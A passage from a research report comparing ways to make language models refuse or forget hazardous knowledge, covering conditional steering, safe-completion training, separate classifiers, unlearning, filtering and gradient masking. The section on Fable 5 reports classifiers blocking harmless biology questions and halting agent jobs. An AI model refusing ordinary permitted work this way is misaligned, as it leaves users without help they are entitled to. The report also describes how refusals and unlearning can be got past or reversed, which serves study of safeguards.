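Here *h* is the activation, *v* is the refusal direction and *α* is the steering strength. The switch *f* is 1 if the condition is met and 0 if it isn't. The condition is met when the absolute cosine similarity between *h* and a condition direction, which represents the chosen subject, passes a threshold.

The toy activations from the start of the report illustrate this, with a condition direction of (0.6, 0.8) and a threshold of 0.8. The refused request at (6, 3) has a cosine similarity of 6 / 6.71 ≈ 0.89 with the condition direction, which is above the threshold, so the program adds the refusal direction. The vaccine question at (2, 0) has a similarity of 1.2 / 2 = 0.6, which is below the threshold, so the program doesn't change its activation.

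Lee and colleagues calculated the refusal direction without any dangerous requests. They took 100 ordinary instructions, such as "Explain dark matter", and added typical openings of refusals and of compliant replies. The direction is based on the difference between those openings, so it should contain very little information about harm, unlike the direction Arditi and colleagues calculated.

The condition direction makes refusal depend on the subject of the request. For their first test, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful requests covering the 45 categories of SORRY-Bench and compared them with ordinary instructions. An automated search then chose the layer, the threshold, and whether a high or a low similarity should trigger refusal. In one model, a similarity *below* 0.048 marked harmful requests. The search selects whatever separates the two groups, so the direction need not point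 towards harm.

They tested the rule on 450 new harmful requests and 500 new harmless ones.

| Model | Harmful refused, before (%) | Harmful refused, with rule (%) | Harmless refused, before (%) | Harmless refused, with rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 | 45.8 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| OLMo | 53.1 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had trained to refuse, declined 76.2% of the same harmful requests and 2.0% of the harmless ones. The rule's low over-refusal is less impressive because the harmless test requests came from the same collection as the harmless examples used to build the condition. They were ordinary instructions, without the alarming words found in XSTest's safe questions, so the rule could have separated them from the harmful requests partly by style.

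In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues controlled for style better by rewriting each of 1,300 ordinary instructions into five versions, one each about hate speech, crime planning, sexual content, legal opinions and health consultations. They calculated each condition direction by comparing one category with the other four and with the original instructions. Kasliwal and colleagues later used the same five categories.

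The rules also worked for the harmless subjects. Llama 3.1 already refused requests about crime and hate speech. Lee and colleagues added conditions for legal and health questions, and the model refused those too while still answering ordinary instructions. Conditions can also be joined with "or", but rules that removed some refusals while adding others tended to interfere with each other.

A developer can also reverse a condition so that the model refuses everything *except* the chosen subject, which would suit an assistant meant to answer only health questions. The reversed conditions also worked on four subjects that Lee and colleagues had not used to build them (gambling, financial advice, privacy violations and malware). Restricting a model to hate speech worked better than restricting it to legal opinions. Across categories, a condition worked better the further the chosen subject was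 in meaning from the others, as measured by a separate language model. This measure does not account for how dangerous a subject is.

In conditional steering, reversing the harm condition makes a model refuse harmless requests and leaves its replies to harmful ones unchanged. This is close to the test described at the start of the report, in which the developer keeps the procedure but swaps the labels. Conditional steering passes with one change of sign, so it is a content-neutral method.

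It is less clear how finely the method can distinguish between requests on the same subject. The condition direction averages over every word of a request, which suits it to recognising the request's topic. Lee and colleagues separated legal questions from health questions, but they did not try to separate a question about designing a vaccine from one about making the same virus spread more easily. More examples might not help much, because performance levelled off quickly as they added data. They suggest that performance depends more on whether the model already represents the distinction and how well the examples capture it.

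### Safe completions

An answer to a question about how viruses spread can be safe or dangerous, depending on how detailed it is. With refusal tokens and conditional steering, the model either refuses the whole request or answers it. Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, instead rewards the model based on what its answer contains.

Yuan and colleagues describe training in two stages. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer to a harmless question, a general answer without operational detail when the policy restricts the content, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. The second stage is reinforcement learning with the reward described earlier, which multiplies a reply's helpfulness by its safety. A reply can count as helpful if it does what the user asked or serves the user's wider aims, for example by suggesting a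 safer method.

OpenAI also had to rewrite its policy on wrongdoing. Under the old policy, the model refused requests that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or came too close to doing so. Under the new one, the test is whether the reply would make harmful action materially easier. For example, the model may give a broad overview of well-known car theft methods, but not specific, usable guidance. A similar policy for biology could let the model explain why some viruses spread more easily than others, but not provide a laboratory procedure.

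However, if a user says they intend to blow up a building, the policy requires the model to refuse even general information that it would give to other users.

The reward can also favor minor violations. Suppose a fully compliant reply scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. A more detailed reply that slightly breaks the policy might score 0.9 and 0.7, for a reward of 0.63, so the model would learn to prefer it. A serious violation, with a safety score of zero, gets a reward of zero however helpful it is. How well the method enforces the policy therefore depends on how strictly the safety grader scores borderline replies.

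Yuan and colleagues compared this method with refusal training by training two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The versions had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same data, and were meant to differ only in the type of safety training. The researchers also compared o3, which had refusal training, with GPT-5, but those two models differ in many other ways.

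They tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related requests sampled from ChatGPT. More than half concerned wrongdoing, including biological and cybersecurity risks, and others concerned erotic content, hate speech or private information. Each model replied four times to each request. A reasoning model judged whether each reply was safe and how helpful it was. It also sorted the requests into benign, malicious and dual-use. Dual-use requests seem legitimate but could be harmful if answered in enough detail.

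In the matched comparison, safe-completion training made replies to dual-use requests safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. Across both comparisons, Yuan and colleagues also found that the safe-completion models were substantially more helpful and that their remaining safety failures were less severe. The safety gain on dual-use requests matters most for hazard-specific refusal, because the danger of these requests is the hardest to judge from the subject alone.

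When asked the pyrotechnics question in the same wording that o3 had answered in full, GPT-5 withheld the figures, referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to write a checklist of questions for a supplier. GPT-5's reply to this question depended on what the information could be used for, whereas o3's had depended on the tone of the request.

Yuan and colleagues averaged helpfulness only over replies that the grader marked safe, so the averages for two models can cover different sets of requests. "Safe" here means compliant with OpenAI's policies. If the refusal-trained version learned from the older policy on wrongdoing, some of the difference could come from the new policy rather than the reward.

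Danger enters the reward formula only through the policy that determines the safety score. OpenAI already uses the method for erotic content, which can break a policy without helping anyone cause injury. A developer could also write a policy under which any mention of an election candidate scored zero for safety. A polite refusal that directs the user elsewhere would then earn the highest reward for a question about next month's election.

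Such a policy would lose most of the method's distinctive benefit, though. Safe completions improve on refusals when a question has a useful answer that isn't dangerous, which requires a rule for telling harmless detail from harmful detail. For wrongdoing, OpenAI uses its rule about making harmful action easier, but a blanket ban on a subject has no equivalent. The training procedure could probably be applied to any subject, although its main advantage depends on harm that varies with the level of detail. Yuan and colleagues did not test it on an arbitrary harmless subject.

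### Separate classifiers for biology and cybersecurity

A developer can also leave the model as it is and put a second system in front of it. Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026). Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

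The main safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect requests and replies in a restricted area. When a classifier flags one, a less capable Claude model takes over. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Opus 4.8 handles the blocked cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 handles the biology ones. Users therefore often still get an answer, so a mistaken block inconveniences them less than a flat refusal would.

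Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company builds its biology classifier. Staff write rules that separate restricted content from allowed content, generate training examples from the rules, and train the classifier on those examples. To change what Fable blocks, they rewrite the rules and retrain the classifier, without retraining Fable.

The company deliberately sets the classifier to catch some requests that are very likely harmless, which reduces the chance of missing a dangerous one. The classifier is also meant to block dual-use requests, even though many of the people sending them have good reasons. In August 2026, these included requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

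Better rules can shrink the margin but can't fully solve the dual-use problem. Anthropic points out that scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack could send the same request word for word, which would leave a classifier no boundary pair to learn from.

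Anthropic adjusts its safeguards according to who is asking. It has separate verification programmes for security teams and life scientists, and the one for life scientists loosens only the biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The company also limits access by purpose. Business customers outside the security programme can use Mythos 5.2 through a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether they get fixed, according to Pogorelec.

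### Complaints about Fable's biology blocks

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its biology classifier blocked almost everything on the subject. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, complained that a model marketed for scientific research could not explain what a prion is without passing the question to a weaker model. AIChief's *Claude Fable dodges the powerhouse of the cell* describes a similar failure on a question about mitochondria. *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, in the trade publication pharmaphorum, reports a backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions.

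An independent tester, seconds0, sent Fable 5 120 questions, including some from university-level exams. The blocked questions included a chemistry question about which senses detect chemicals and a medical question about how long muscles take to replenish an energy store after hard exercise. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, these blocks produced an error instead of an answer from another model. The tester warned that one such error could halt a larger job shared between several AI agents.

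In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the launch, Zvi estimated that the safeguards for biology, cybersecurity and AI development activated about 5% of the time. He called them overeager and imprecise, and focused on not missing anything dangerous. Silicon Canals reports that Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had recently joined Anthropic, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

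Anthropic didn't dispute the main complaint, having already written in its launch announcement that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would sometimes block harmless requests. In August, it defended the broad classifier by saying that it allowed an earlier release, by weeks or months, to people who don't work in biology, and that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It also said its tests showed that Fable 5 could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon. It promised biologists fewer mistaken blocks and a way to get access to Mythos.

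This defence is reasonable for a temporary measure, but it also implies that the first classifier was specific to a subject rather than a hazard. The classifier blocked a question about mitochondria because it was about biology, even though it had nothing to do with weapons.

### How much more precise the classifiers have become

Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks several times. The August update cut biology blocks by about 85% across Anthropic's products. In September, Fable 5.1 cut cybersecurity blocks per session in Claude Code by about 60%. In November, early tests of Fable 5.2 showed further drops of about 60% in cybersecurity blocks, 40% in biology blocks and 55% overall, as Pogorelec reports.

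If these reductions can be multiplied, 100 biology blocks at launch would have fallen to about 9 (100 × 0.15 × 0.6), and 100 cybersecurity blocks to about 16 (100 × 0.4 × 0.4). These estimates are rough because Anthropic measured the reductions on different products and users may have changed what they asked.

A classifier can block fewer requests because the rules have changed, even if it has not become more accurate. Anthropic attributes part of the September fall to a rule change that allowed Fable to look for software vulnerabilities. The new classifier therefore correctly allowed some requests that the old one had correctly blocked under the old rules. Writing code that exploits vulnerabilities stayed restricted, as did penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

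The company's descriptions of the biology update also differ. In August, it wrote that the total number of biology-related blocks had fallen by 85%. In September, it wrote that harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine triggered the classifier 85% less often. Both could be true if nearly all the blocks at launch were on such requests, which is plausible given how much the first classifier blocked. But neither figure is an over-refusal rate, which is the share of users' harmless requests that the classifier blocks.

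Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards, so comparing them is another way to measure how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test meant to measure general programming, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The cybersecurity classifier evidently interrupted some of the tasks. The five-point gap understates how often this happened, because the replacement model would have completed some of the interrupted tasks.

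The gap was much smaller for the next version on a science test. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and attributes such gaps to tasks in which the safeguards intervened. But the two gaps come from different tests, so they don't show that the classifiers improved. The 0.7-point gap is also smaller than the margin of error Anthropic gave for Fable 5.1 on the same science test.

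Most of the evidence on robustness, the other side of the trade-off, comes from Anthropic. The company says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. It commissioned two outside organisations to test Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, as well as automated tests by the security company Gray Swan. The tests found no critical failure.

### What the classifiers have to do with danger

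Anthropic decides where to put these classifiers based on how dangerous a model's answers could be. It restricts biology on Fable because its tests suggest that Fable could greatly increase what an attacker can do. Opus 5 may answer the same question because it is less capable in biology. The danger of an answer therefore depends on the model as well as the question, which none of the other three techniques takes into account.

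The classifiers could be trained to block anything that written rules can describe. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) lists four kinds of request that Fable 5 rerouted at launch: cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and model distillation. Distillation means training another model on Fable's replies. Anthropic regards it as a safety risk because the copied abilities could end up in a model without safeguards, but the individual questions and answers may be harmless, such as an exchange about medieval history.

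Fable 5 also had safeguards aimed at people developing advanced language models. Silicon Canals criticised these safeguards for operating silently. According to a changelog from two days after the launch in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), an earlier version had described the safeguards in their initial form. It is debatable whether developing such models is a hazard in the same sense as a pathogen, but the company could restrict it either way.

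Unlike refusal training, a separate biology classifier can't make Fable's underlying model more likely to refuse questions about politics or the law, because Fable and Mythos share the same weights. The model still refuses some requests itself. In the test AIChief describes, Fable passed a question about the nerve agent sarin to Opus, but both models refused to explain how to make anthrax. Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, also refused malicious programming requests about as often as Anthropic's other recent models.

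Fable shares Mythos's weights, so it also contains all of Mythos's knowledge of pathogens and software exploits. The classifiers control who can use that knowledge, and they have to work every time. A developer who didn't want to rely on them would have to remove the knowledge from the weights.

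## Can dangerous knowledge be removed without removing what lies near it?

Removing knowledge from a model goes further than teaching it to refuse. A model that refuses to explain how to make a virus spread more easily may still explain it to someone who gets past the refusal. If the model has lost that knowledge, or never learned it, no rewording of the request will produce the explanation.

Removing dangerous knowledge can also remove harmless knowledge, just as refusal training can make a model refuse harmless requests. The biology model in the earlier example needs knowledge of how viruses enter cells to help design a vaccine, and some of that knowledge would also help someone make a virus more infectious. Removal is specific to the hazard only if it leaves the harmless knowledge around it intact. Developers have tried to do this by corrupting the dangerous knowledge after training, filtering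 it out of the training data, and confining it to a few parameters that they later delete.

### What a refusal leaves in the model

Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, compared refusal with a deeper kind of suppression. They used TOFU, a test in which a model learns facts about invented authors and then has to forget some of them. Their system intervened only when a question was similar enough to the material to be forgotten. One version added an instruction to refuse. The other rotated the model's activations away from those typical of the unwanted material.

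The forgetting score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the model gives less probability to the correct answers. The refusal instruction scored 0.13 when the model had to forget 1% of the authors and 0.14 when it had to forget 5%. The rotation scored 0.68 and 0.63. An instruction to refuse changes what the model writes but barely lowers the probability of the correct answer, so an attacker can still recover that answer.

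The rotation doesn't remove anything from the weights either, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without it. Turani and colleagues therefore recommend it only for models that users reach through a company's servers. For models with published weights, the developer has to change what the weights contain. (Unlearning can also target refusals instead of knowledge, as when Mushtaq and colleagues removed cybersecurity refusals from Mistral and Qwen.)

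### Corrupting knowledge after training

The researchers who created WMDP in 2024 also proposed a method called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which later studies often use for comparison. RMU fine-tunes a finished model so that its activations on hazardous text move towards a random vector (Easley and Farquhar, 2025, *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*). It also trains the model on ordinary text to preserve its other knowledge. In the toy example from the start of the report, training might push the refused request from (6, 3) towards an arbitrary point such as (−4, 5) while trying to keep the vaccine question at (2, 0).

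RMU does well on the usual tests. In a comparison by Turani and colleagues, it lowered the accuracy of Zephyr 7B, an open model, on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 28.2%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell only from 58.9% to 57.5%.

A low score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026) tested models on WMDP biology questions, then asked them to reconsider their answers. It compared RMU with two methods that make hazardous text less probable. One of these, negative preference optimisation, had cut Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 66.9% to 24.9%, but accuracy rose to 47.8% when the model reconsidered. The RMU version stayed at about 27%. Zephyr recovered much less, whichever method had been used.

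Pan and Wang suspect that RMU makes models rigid rather than ignorant. When they told the original Llama that its answer was wrong, it almost always chose another, but the RMU version did so only 17.6% of the time. In another test, which partly addresses this suspicion, they also prevented each model from choosing the same answer again, which left three options. The RMU versions of Llama and Zephyr then chose correctly 37% and 35% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Any knowledge that remained was hard to reach through conversation, but fine-tuning can restore it quickly, as a later comparison with other methods shows.

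### Filtering the training data

A model can't reveal facts it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about hazardous biology from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch.

Their filter had two stages. The first flagged any document containing at least two of 6,178 blocklisted scientific terms, which a language model had extracted from about 15,000 papers on hazardous biology. In the second, a trained classifier selected which flagged documents to discard. The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded every flagged document, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

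A list of terms is a crude way to detect hazardous documents. A random sample of the terms includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory b cells" and "microcephaly", so the strictest filter could discard an article about how a vaccine works. On a test set of labelled documents, the blocklist flagged 98% of the hazardous documents (its recall), but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous (its precision).

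Suppose a filter with these rates discards 8% of a million documents, or 80,000. Of these, 44% (35,200) are hazardous and the other 44,800 are harmless, so the filter discards more harmless documents than hazardous ones. Those 35,200 are 98% of all the hazardous documents, so there are about 35,900 in total and the filter misses about 700.

The real proportion of harmless documents among those discarded was probably higher, because about 36% of the test set was hazardous, far more than on the web, and precision falls when hazardous documents are rarer. When O'Brien and colleagues added the classifier and had it discard only documents it rated as more likely hazardous than not, the filter removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, or 9,400 in a million. If those were all the hazardous ones, about 70,600 of the 80,000 documents discarded without the classifier would be harmless. The classifier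 presumably missed some hazardous documents, so the true number is probably somewhat lower.

On a version of WMDP's biology questions that is harder to guess, the strictest filter cut accuracy from 43.0% to 35.4%. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, accuracy fell from 36.3% to 24.4%, which is about chance. MMLU accuracy fell from 44.9% to 43.2%. Using the classifier in the last stage of pretraining brought MMLU back to 44.8%, and the models still did nearly as badly on hazardous biology.

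Filtering's main advantage is that it is hard to undo. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of hazardous biology text. Circuit breakers, which disrupt a model's activations on forbidden requests, failed much sooner. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid them, while the filtered models still lacked the hazardous knowledge after the same training.

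Filtering removes stored facts from a model but not its ability to use facts it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer to a question about hazardous biology, the models could find and use it. This is a weakness if an attacker can supply the documents. But a company that keeps its weights private could give a filtered model access to restricted papers only when verified scientists are using it.

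### Confining knowledge to parameters that are later deleted

A model still learns from the hazardous documents that a filter misses. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) tried to deal with this by controlling where a model stores what it learns. For each training example, the training program calculates the gradient, which determines how much to adjust every parameter. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments so that chosen examples change only a chosen part of the network.

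In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on children's stories and treated every story containing a word such as "forest" or "tree" as unwanted. They added extra units to the network, directed what the model learned from the unwanted stories into those units, and then deleted the units.

Another experiment showed that routing can also capture related knowledge that wasn't labeled. Researchers directed what a model learned about the word "California" into a single coordinate of its activations. After training, the words most closely aligned with that coordinate also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers hadn't routed those words. They call this effect absorption. It helps when someone has failed to label a dangerous document, because what the model learns from it tends to end up in the same place as what it learns from labeled ones. But absorption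 could also make removal less specific, since a developer who deleted the coordinate to remove what the model knows about California would probably remove some of what it knows about Oregon too.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. To remove biology, it works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for biology. In the main test, this was one of the 32 attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units that process the information at each position.
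2. The developer sorts the training text into three groups: text labelled as biology, text confidently labelled as something else, and text with no label.
3. The model trains on all three groups, with a different rule for each.
4. When training ends, the developer sets all the biology parameters to zero.

The rules in the third step determine which parameters each kind of text can change.

| Training text | State of the model while it processes the text | Biology parameters | Other parameters |
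|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All parameters active | Change | Stay the same |
| Labelled as another subject | Biology parameters set to zero | Stay the same | Change |
| Unlabelled | All parameters active | Change | Change |

If an article labelled as biology would normally change a biology parameter by 0.2 and another parameter by 0.3, training makes only the first change. When the model trains on other subjects, the biology parameters are switched off. The model learns to work without them, so deleting them later does less damage.

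Most of the text in the main test had no label, so the method relied on absorption. Shilov and colleagues tested for absorption in a separate model trained on two languages, one of them unwanted. Even without masking, text in the unwanted language mostly changed the parameters reserved for it. Once those parameters had begun to specialise, new text on the same subject tended to reinforce them.

### The Wikipedia test

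For the main test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. They labeled the articles using Wikipedia's topic classifier, and biology made up 3.7% of the text. They compared their method with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and the environment, where biology often appears.

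Each loss of knowledge is expressed as an equivalent reduction in the computing power used in training. A 38% loss means the model predicted text on a subject only as well as an ordinary model trained with 62% of the computing power.

| Method | Biology (%) | Medicine, chemistry and environment (%) | General knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
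| Selective gradient masking | 99 | 38 | 5 to 6 |

The negative numbers are gains. The filtered models used the same computing power on fewer subjects, so they learned more about the rest. Selective gradient masking slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6% (5% according to the paper's appendix).

Shilov and colleagues conclude that their method, gradient masking, offers the best trade-off, because at any given level of knowledge about nearby subjects, it left less knowledge of biology than filtering did. But among the finished models in the table, the weak filter removed nearly as much knowledge of biology as gradient masking (95% against 99%) and far less knowledge of medicine, chemistry and environmental science (7% against 38%).

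Whether gradient masking is worth the damage to medical knowledge depends on how dangerous the remaining knowledge is. After weak filtering, the model knew as much biology as an ordinary model trained with 5% of the computing power, compared with 1% after gradient masking. That difference hardly matters for general biology, but a developer might accept the damage to medicine to remove more of the knowledge that could help someone start an epidemic. Shilov and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example, so the few hazardous documents that escape a filter could matter more.

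Absorption may explain much of the damage to nearby subjects. Medical articles contain biology, and most of them had no label, so what the model learned from them could be stored in the biology parameters. Deleting those parameters would then remove the biology that the weak filter missed, but also some medicine.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing biology knowledge by fine-tuning each model on a mixture of biology and other text. They also tested a model that had learned biology normally and then gone through RMU. The RMU model reached the level of an ordinary model after 13 million tokens of biology, the weakly filtered model after 85 million, and the strictly filtered and gradient-masked models after 92 million each. The whole training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology. RMU had evidently left most of the knowledge in place, whereas the other models had to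 learn much of it again.

Gradient masking also left some biology that was easy to recover. When both models started with the same general knowledge, the masked model improved faster than the weakly filtered one early in fine-tuning, but the two took about equally long to recover fully. All these results measure how well small models predict text. Shilov and colleagues didn't use WMDP because their models were too small to give meaningful scores on it.

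A single training run can also produce two models, one with the biology parameters for vetted scientists and one without them that a company could offer to the public. The main version of the method did this poorly because its model had an 85% loss in biology even before those parameters were deleted. With looser masking, the loss was 30% before the deletion and 88% after.

### Removing harmless knowledge

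Selective gradient masking works just as well when the unwanted knowledge is harmless. Shilov and colleagues used it to remove Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled, yet the finished model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. The stories about trees show that gradient routing doesn't depend on the content being dangerous either.

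Spanish is an easy subject to separate. It shares few words with English, so a model can lose it without losing much that it needs for English stories. Research on vaccines, by contrast, shares its vocabulary, methods and basic facts with research on making viruses more infectious. Success with Spanish shows that the method works even when the subject isn't dangerous, but it is weak evidence that the method could separate a dangerous part of virology from the rest.

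Data filtering is content-neutral too, and O'Brien and colleagues say their approach could be applied to other subjects. However, other researchers who filtered toxic text out of training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. If they are right, the success of filtering depends on how knowledge is spread through the training data, not on how dangerous it is, so filtering could remove the details of an obscure medieval battle as easily as those of a pathogen.

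### What WMDP measures

Most claims about removing hazardous knowledge from larger models rest on WMDP, so any flaws in its questions affect those claims. Easley and Farquhar rated a sample of 128 of its cybersecurity questions by hand and judged 20 harmless, including one about which command changes a file's permissions and another about which program compresses files.

This changes what counts as a good score. Before unlearning, the model they studied, Gemma 2 9B, answered 58% of the cybersecurity questions correctly. If it lost only the dangerous knowledge, it would guess on 108 of the 128 questions and could still answer the other 20 as well as before:

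(108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58) / 128 ≈ 0.30

A model that answered all 20 harmless questions correctly and guessed on the rest would score about 37%. A model that falls to 25% has probably lost harmless knowledge as well, so researchers who treat 25% as the ideal reward methods for removing too much.

Models can also get answers right without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the biology questions. They discarded every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 of the original 1,273.

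WMDP also comes with a collection of hazardous texts for use in unlearning, but these fit the cybersecurity questions poorly. In *SHRED* (2026), Hu, Rostami and colleagues searched the texts for distinctive words from each correct answer. They found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. When they read the first five cybersecurity matches, only one was genuine. For instance, a question about protecting a program's return address had matched a document about the addresses of network devices. They estimate that the texts teach the answers to only 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions.

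Five examples are too few for a precise estimate, and Hu and colleagues didn't check the biology matches in the same way. But if the estimate is even roughly right, a method that removed only the knowledge in the texts would barely lower the cybersecurity score. Their own method lowered it by about three to five points. RMU lowers it much further, and they argue that it does this by disrupting the model's reasoning about the whole field, including questions the texts never covered.

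A developer might welcome that, because the aim is usually to stop a model from helping with attacks, not to make it forget particular documents. But it also means a low WMDP score can come from a broad loss of cybersecurity ability as well as from the removal of dangerous facts.

### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

Researchers usually check for collateral damage with MMLU, including for two methods published in 2026, *ICCU* and *UnlearningSoup*. But MMLU covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, and few are close to any hazard. If all 57 counted equally and a model's virology score fell from 59% to the 25% expected from guessing, its overall score would fall by only 34 / 57 ≈ 0.6 points. RMU's loss of 1.4 points in Zephyr could therefore be a slight loss in every subject or an almost total loss in two.

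O'Brien and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by scoring high-school and college biology separately. They left virology and medical genomics out of that score because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP. This is understandable, but it means the score omits the harmless knowledge a biology filter is most likely to damage.

In cybersecurity, Easley and Farquhar measured nearby knowledge directly, using harmless questions about computing. They compared RMU with their own method, LIRA, which trains a model to represent requests for unwanted knowledge as if they were ordinary requests. A third method, gradient difference, trains the model to predict unwanted text badly and other text well. The table shows the changes in Gemma 2 9B. The error measures how badly the model predicts the correct answers, so an increase means lost knowledge.

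| Method | WMDP cybersecurity accuracy (points) | Error on harmless computing questions | MMLU accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIRA | −21.2 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| RMU | −24.0 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Gradient difference | −1.1 | +1.9 | +0.9 |

Gradient difference seriously damaged the model's knowledge of harmless computing, but its MMLU score went up, so anyone who checked only MMLU would have missed the damage.

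RMU and LIRA caused no measurable damage to models' knowledge of harmless computing. The harmless questions covered general computing, and the models had trained on similar material to preserve that knowledge. This result does not necessarily contradict the view of Hu and colleagues that RMU disrupts a whole field, because they had security questions in mind. RMU may therefore be specific to a subject rather than to a hazard, preserving knowledge of ordinary computing while damaging most of what a model knows about security, including what defenders need.

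Some damage appears only over several turns of conversation, so a test that asks one question at a time would not detect it. Pan and Wang found that RMU models could write much worse and respond less well to the user once hazardous material had come up in a dialogue. For example, a doctor who mentioned a dangerous pathogen early on might get poor answers to harmless questions later.

Better tests exist for other kinds of knowledge. RWKU, which tests whether a model can forget 200 famous people, also includes more than 11,000 questions about neighbouring facts that the model should keep. WMDP has no such check, according to a comparison by Hu and colleagues. An equivalent for biology would pair two questions about the same virus, one on knowledge the model should forget and one on knowledge it should keep, like the boundary pairs used to test refusal.

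More precise training text can also reduce the damage. *RepSelect* (2026) describes rewriting the unlearning material as short sentences that state only the harmful fact, which greatly reduced the disruption to the rest of the model. Someone must first separate that fact from its context, which is often difficult with WMDP because many of its answers are long or mostly harmless. The researchers kept only 189 of the 1,273 biology questions after removing duplicates, questions that test skills, and questions whose answers were too long or awkward to separate.

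## Are refusals of political subjects made in the same way as refusals of dangerous ones?

Political refusals seem to share some mechanisms with refusals of dangerous requests, but they have different triggers. The comparison is useful because many political requests pose no danger of the usual kind. López-Ávila and colleagues trained a model to refuse requests for propaganda, which is arguably harmful, but helping someone with a peaceful petition about pensions would hurt nobody. If developers can train a model to refuse the petition in the same way as help with a pathogen, refusal training doesn't require the refused request to be dangerous.

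Most of the evidence comes from Chinese models, because China's rules require political restrictions and several Chinese companies publish their models' weights.

### One set of rules for politics and danger

China's Interim Measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) explains that the measures require AI systems to "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and forbid them to promote terrorism, violence, obscenity or discrimination. According to *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), providers must also restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability.

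Technical documents turn these broad duties into tests. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), by China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, says that a company registering a service should assess it against 31 risks and submit a report. The assessment includes a bank of questions that the model should refuse. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which translated the document, notes that other countries also recognise some of the risks, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal information. The document's guidelines on answering questions about China's political system and history are specific to China. It also tells providers to watch for people using AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

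*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard based on this document, took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud helped draft it. Models must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously invite "illegal and unhealthy information", and must answer all others. At least 90% of a sample of a model's output must be free of all 31 risks. The standard suggests fine-tuning models on examples that people have labelled for safety, and the labels should cover every risk on the list.

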